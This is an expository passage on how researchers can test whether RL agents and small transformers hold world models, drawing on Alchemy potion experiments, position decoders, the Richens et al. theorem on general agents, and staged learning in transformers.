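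Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for signs of planning in agents playing a survival game. The agents were model-free, meaning they learned which actions bring reward without a built-in system for predicting what would happen next. Each agent moved around a 96 × 96 grid but saw only a 9 × 11 window of it. It had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators.

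The agents first explored in widening loops, then took direct routes back to places where they had found food. They tended to return to places where they had seen more cows, their food, and to avoid places where they had met more predators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues then trained a decoder, a simple formula, to estimate the agent's position from the network's internal activity. Using the activity at a single moment, the decoder did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future.

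Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behaviour. The agents certainly used memory to decide where to go, but the evidence that they planned is weaker. During training, the network had to predict its own position as well as earn rewards. When the researchers removed the prediction task, the decoder no longer did better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. The position information that the decoder could read therefore depended on a training task designed to put it there.

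An agent's future position can also be predictable when the agent has no plan. Someone walking steadily north will probably be further north in 50 steps, whether or not they have a destination in mind. A stronger test would try to decode the agent's destination while its direction still fits two or more possible food sources.

Decoding would raise a similar problem in the potion test. A researcher might train a decoder to predict what green does from the network's activity after the agent has used only red. The decoder could succeed because the network remembers what red did and the decoder has learned that green does the opposite. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the general point that the knowledge may lie in the agent, the decoder or the combination of the two.

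One solution is to train the decoder only on moments when the agent has used green but not red, so that it learns how the network stores green's effect, and then test it on moments when the agent has used red but not green. The decoder could not have learned the link between the colours from its training, so if it still reads green's effect correctly, the network must have computed that effect from red's. As a final check, the researcher can alter the network's record of what red did and see whether the agent's preference for green changes as the pairs predict.

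### When success implies a model of the world

Behaviour alone can sometimes prove that an agent has information about how its world works. Richens and colleagues proved this for agents that can achieve many goals, each made up of several sub-goals. In the two-step task, such a goal might be "reach room 1, then room 2, then room 1 again".

Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a goal, and let δ be the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. At δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to n sub-goals. Now take an action that leads from one state to another with probability P. The theorem shows that someone who knows only what the agent would do for each goal can calculate an estimate of P that satisfies

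|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the two-step task, option A leads to room 1 with probability 0.7. With δ at 0.1 and n = 2, an estimate of this probability could be off by as much as 0.68, which makes it useless. The maximum error falls to 0.10 for n = 50 and 0.03 for n = 500. An agent that succeeds at long and varied sequences of goals must therefore have accurate information about what its actions do.

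The proof works by giving the agent goals with two incompatible ways to succeed and watching which it attempts. For example, the agent could succeed by pressing a left button and then reaching room 1 at least seven times in ten tries of option A, or by pressing a right button and then reaching it six times or fewer. The probability of reaching it at least seven times is 0.65, so a perfect agent presses left. If the researcher raises the threshold to eight, the probability falls to 0.38 and the agent presses right. A researcher who didn't know the probability that a single try of option A leads to room 1 could conclude from these two choices that it is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

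The theorem needs several conditions:

- The agent can see the complete state of its world.
- The world has a finite number of states, and its rules don't change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and it meets the required success rate on the goals used in the proof.

The last condition may matter less in practice. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

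The first condition rules out a direct application to Alchemy, because the player can't see the chemistry. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden parts of its world. The Alchemy agents also had only one goal, to score points, whereas the theorem is about agents that accept different goals.

The idea behind the theorem still suggests a useful experiment, in which a researcher trains an agent to accept requests, such as turning a particular stone into one worth −1. An agent that has learned many separate responses for raising a stone's value may be unable to use the same potions to lower it. If the agent uses the pairs correctly for goals it didn't encounter in training, it is more likely to have information about the potions that doesn't depend on one way of scoring points.

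A second theorem covers agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, no method can use its choices to set a useful limit on the probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally likely to lead to room 1. For any one-step goal, always choosing A is as good as any other strategy, whether that probability is 10% or 90%, so the agent doesn't need to know the probability to choose well.

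One-step choices are still some evidence about the pairs. An agent that reliably picks green over yellow in the right situations shows that it ranks one above the other, even if we can't recover the probabilities. The result also applies to how the agent works, so it isn't an objection to using one-step look-ahead in the two models.

Richens and colleagues use "contain" in their title to mean that the agent's policy has enough information to reconstruct a model of the world. They prove this, but they don't prove that the agent uses such a model to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what it knows. In principle, an enormous list of the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem.

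### When and where the agent learned the rule

An agent may represent the pairs without having learned them by playing. Wang and colleagues' agent with the extra belief state received the pairs' consequences as input, and a language model's training text may have described Alchemy. The simplest check is to test copies of the network saved at different points in training. If the agent learned the pairs by playing, the earliest copies should not use them.

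*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) followed this kind of learning in a small transformer with about 2 million parameters. The network learned from worked examples instead of by playing for rewards. Each problem listed what potions did to stones in one chemistry, and the network had to predict what another potion would do to a given stone. All the chemistries had complete cubes, and the test used chemistries the network had not seen.

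In the experiment most relevant here, the list leaves out one pair of colours, such as yellow and orange, and the question is about one of them. The other two pairs connect the eight stones into two separate groups of four, and the missing pair must carry stones from one group to the other. The network learned to solve this in three stages, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

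- From about epoch 20 to 100, it learned to answer with one of the eight stones in the list, out of 108 possible stones.
- From about epoch 100 to 240, it learned which stone was right within the correct group, but still couldn't tell which group that was.
- From about epoch 220 to 320, it learned to choose the other group, and its answers became almost completely accurate.

The second stage came before the third because the network was using the stones' values to guess which were neighbours. For example, a stone worth +15 can only turn into one worth +1. Two of a stone's three neighbours are in its own group, so for a while this shortcut made the network choose the wrong group more often. When Saha and colleagues hid all the values from the trained network, its accuracy fell below 10%.

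The network could reach the last stage without learning that potions come in opposite pairs. The list shows neither yellow nor orange, so the network can't infer one from the other. It only has to work out where the missing pair leads. The question always involves a potion that changes the stone, so the network could answer correctly without telling yellow from orange.

To find out when a network learns about opposites, the researcher should leave only one colour out of the list. If the list shows what orange does, the network can predict what yellow does by reversing orange's effect. The questions should include stones that yellow can't change, because the direction of the effect matters only when they are included.

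Because of the sudden jumps, a researcher who tests only one copy of a network, taken twenty epochs before a jump, might conclude that the network can't learn a rule it is about to learn. Running the informed and uninformed models on copies from throughout training would avoid this mistake. The epoch numbers don't transfer to other agents, because Saha and colleagues analysed their earliest runs to succeed, and networks trained with some settings never completed the later stages.

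Knowing a rule in one form doesn't guarantee knowing it in another. When the list showed each potion's effect separately, the network learned to predict the result of two to five potions in a row at about the same speed, regardless of the number of potions. When the list showed only the combined results of several potions and the network had to predict the effect of a single one, learning took longer as the sequences got longer. Saha and colleagues trained separate networks for these tasks, so the difference is in how hard the tasks are to learn. Testing one trained network on both kinds of question would show how flexibly it can use what it has learned.

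### Whether behaviour is enough for understanding

Some people would say that an agent understands the pairs if it uses them correctly in a wide enough range of situations. This is how we usually judge other people. If someone tries the left tap in an unfamiliar kitchen, finds it cold and reaches for the right one, we can say they know how taps work without examining their brain.

A behavioural standard also avoids favouring one internal design, since two networks might store the pairs in completely different ways and use them equally well. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from acting and perceiving without explicit internal representations. Richens and colleagues' theorem challenges part of this view, because it shows that broad success requires information about the world. But it also supports a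 behavioural standard, since the proof relies only on what the agent would do.

The main argument against a behavioural standard is that very different processes can produce the same choices. For example, the latent-state agent in the two-step task looked like a planner until the routes changed. Any real test covers a limited number of situations, and an agent that passes it may fail in a situation it didn't cover.

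An agent can also behave as if it has a belief without having it. Richens and colleagues discuss representation theorems, which show that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising some value according to some set of beliefs. They point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and values even to an agent that acts completely at random. The same caution applies to the potion test, where the belief states belong to the models, not the agent.

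Behaviour can also fail to show what an agent knows, because an agent may have an accurate model of its world but plan badly. Richens and colleagues accept that their method could miss the model in that case, whereas looking inside the network might find it.

The disagreement is about whether two agents that would act the same way in every possible situation could still differ in understanding. People who think they couldn't will look inside a network only to predict its behavior in untested situations. The objection to their view is that an agent could pass every test by looking up each action in an enormous list of correct ones, yet it would seem to understand nothing.

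No Alchemy agent could be a list of that kind. If a trial has two potions of each colour, there are about 4 trillion ways to use all twelve on three stones, even without counting the different results they could have. A network with a few million parameters can't store a separate response for each. If it plays well in chemistries it has never encountered, it must rely on regularities, but these may not include the pairs.
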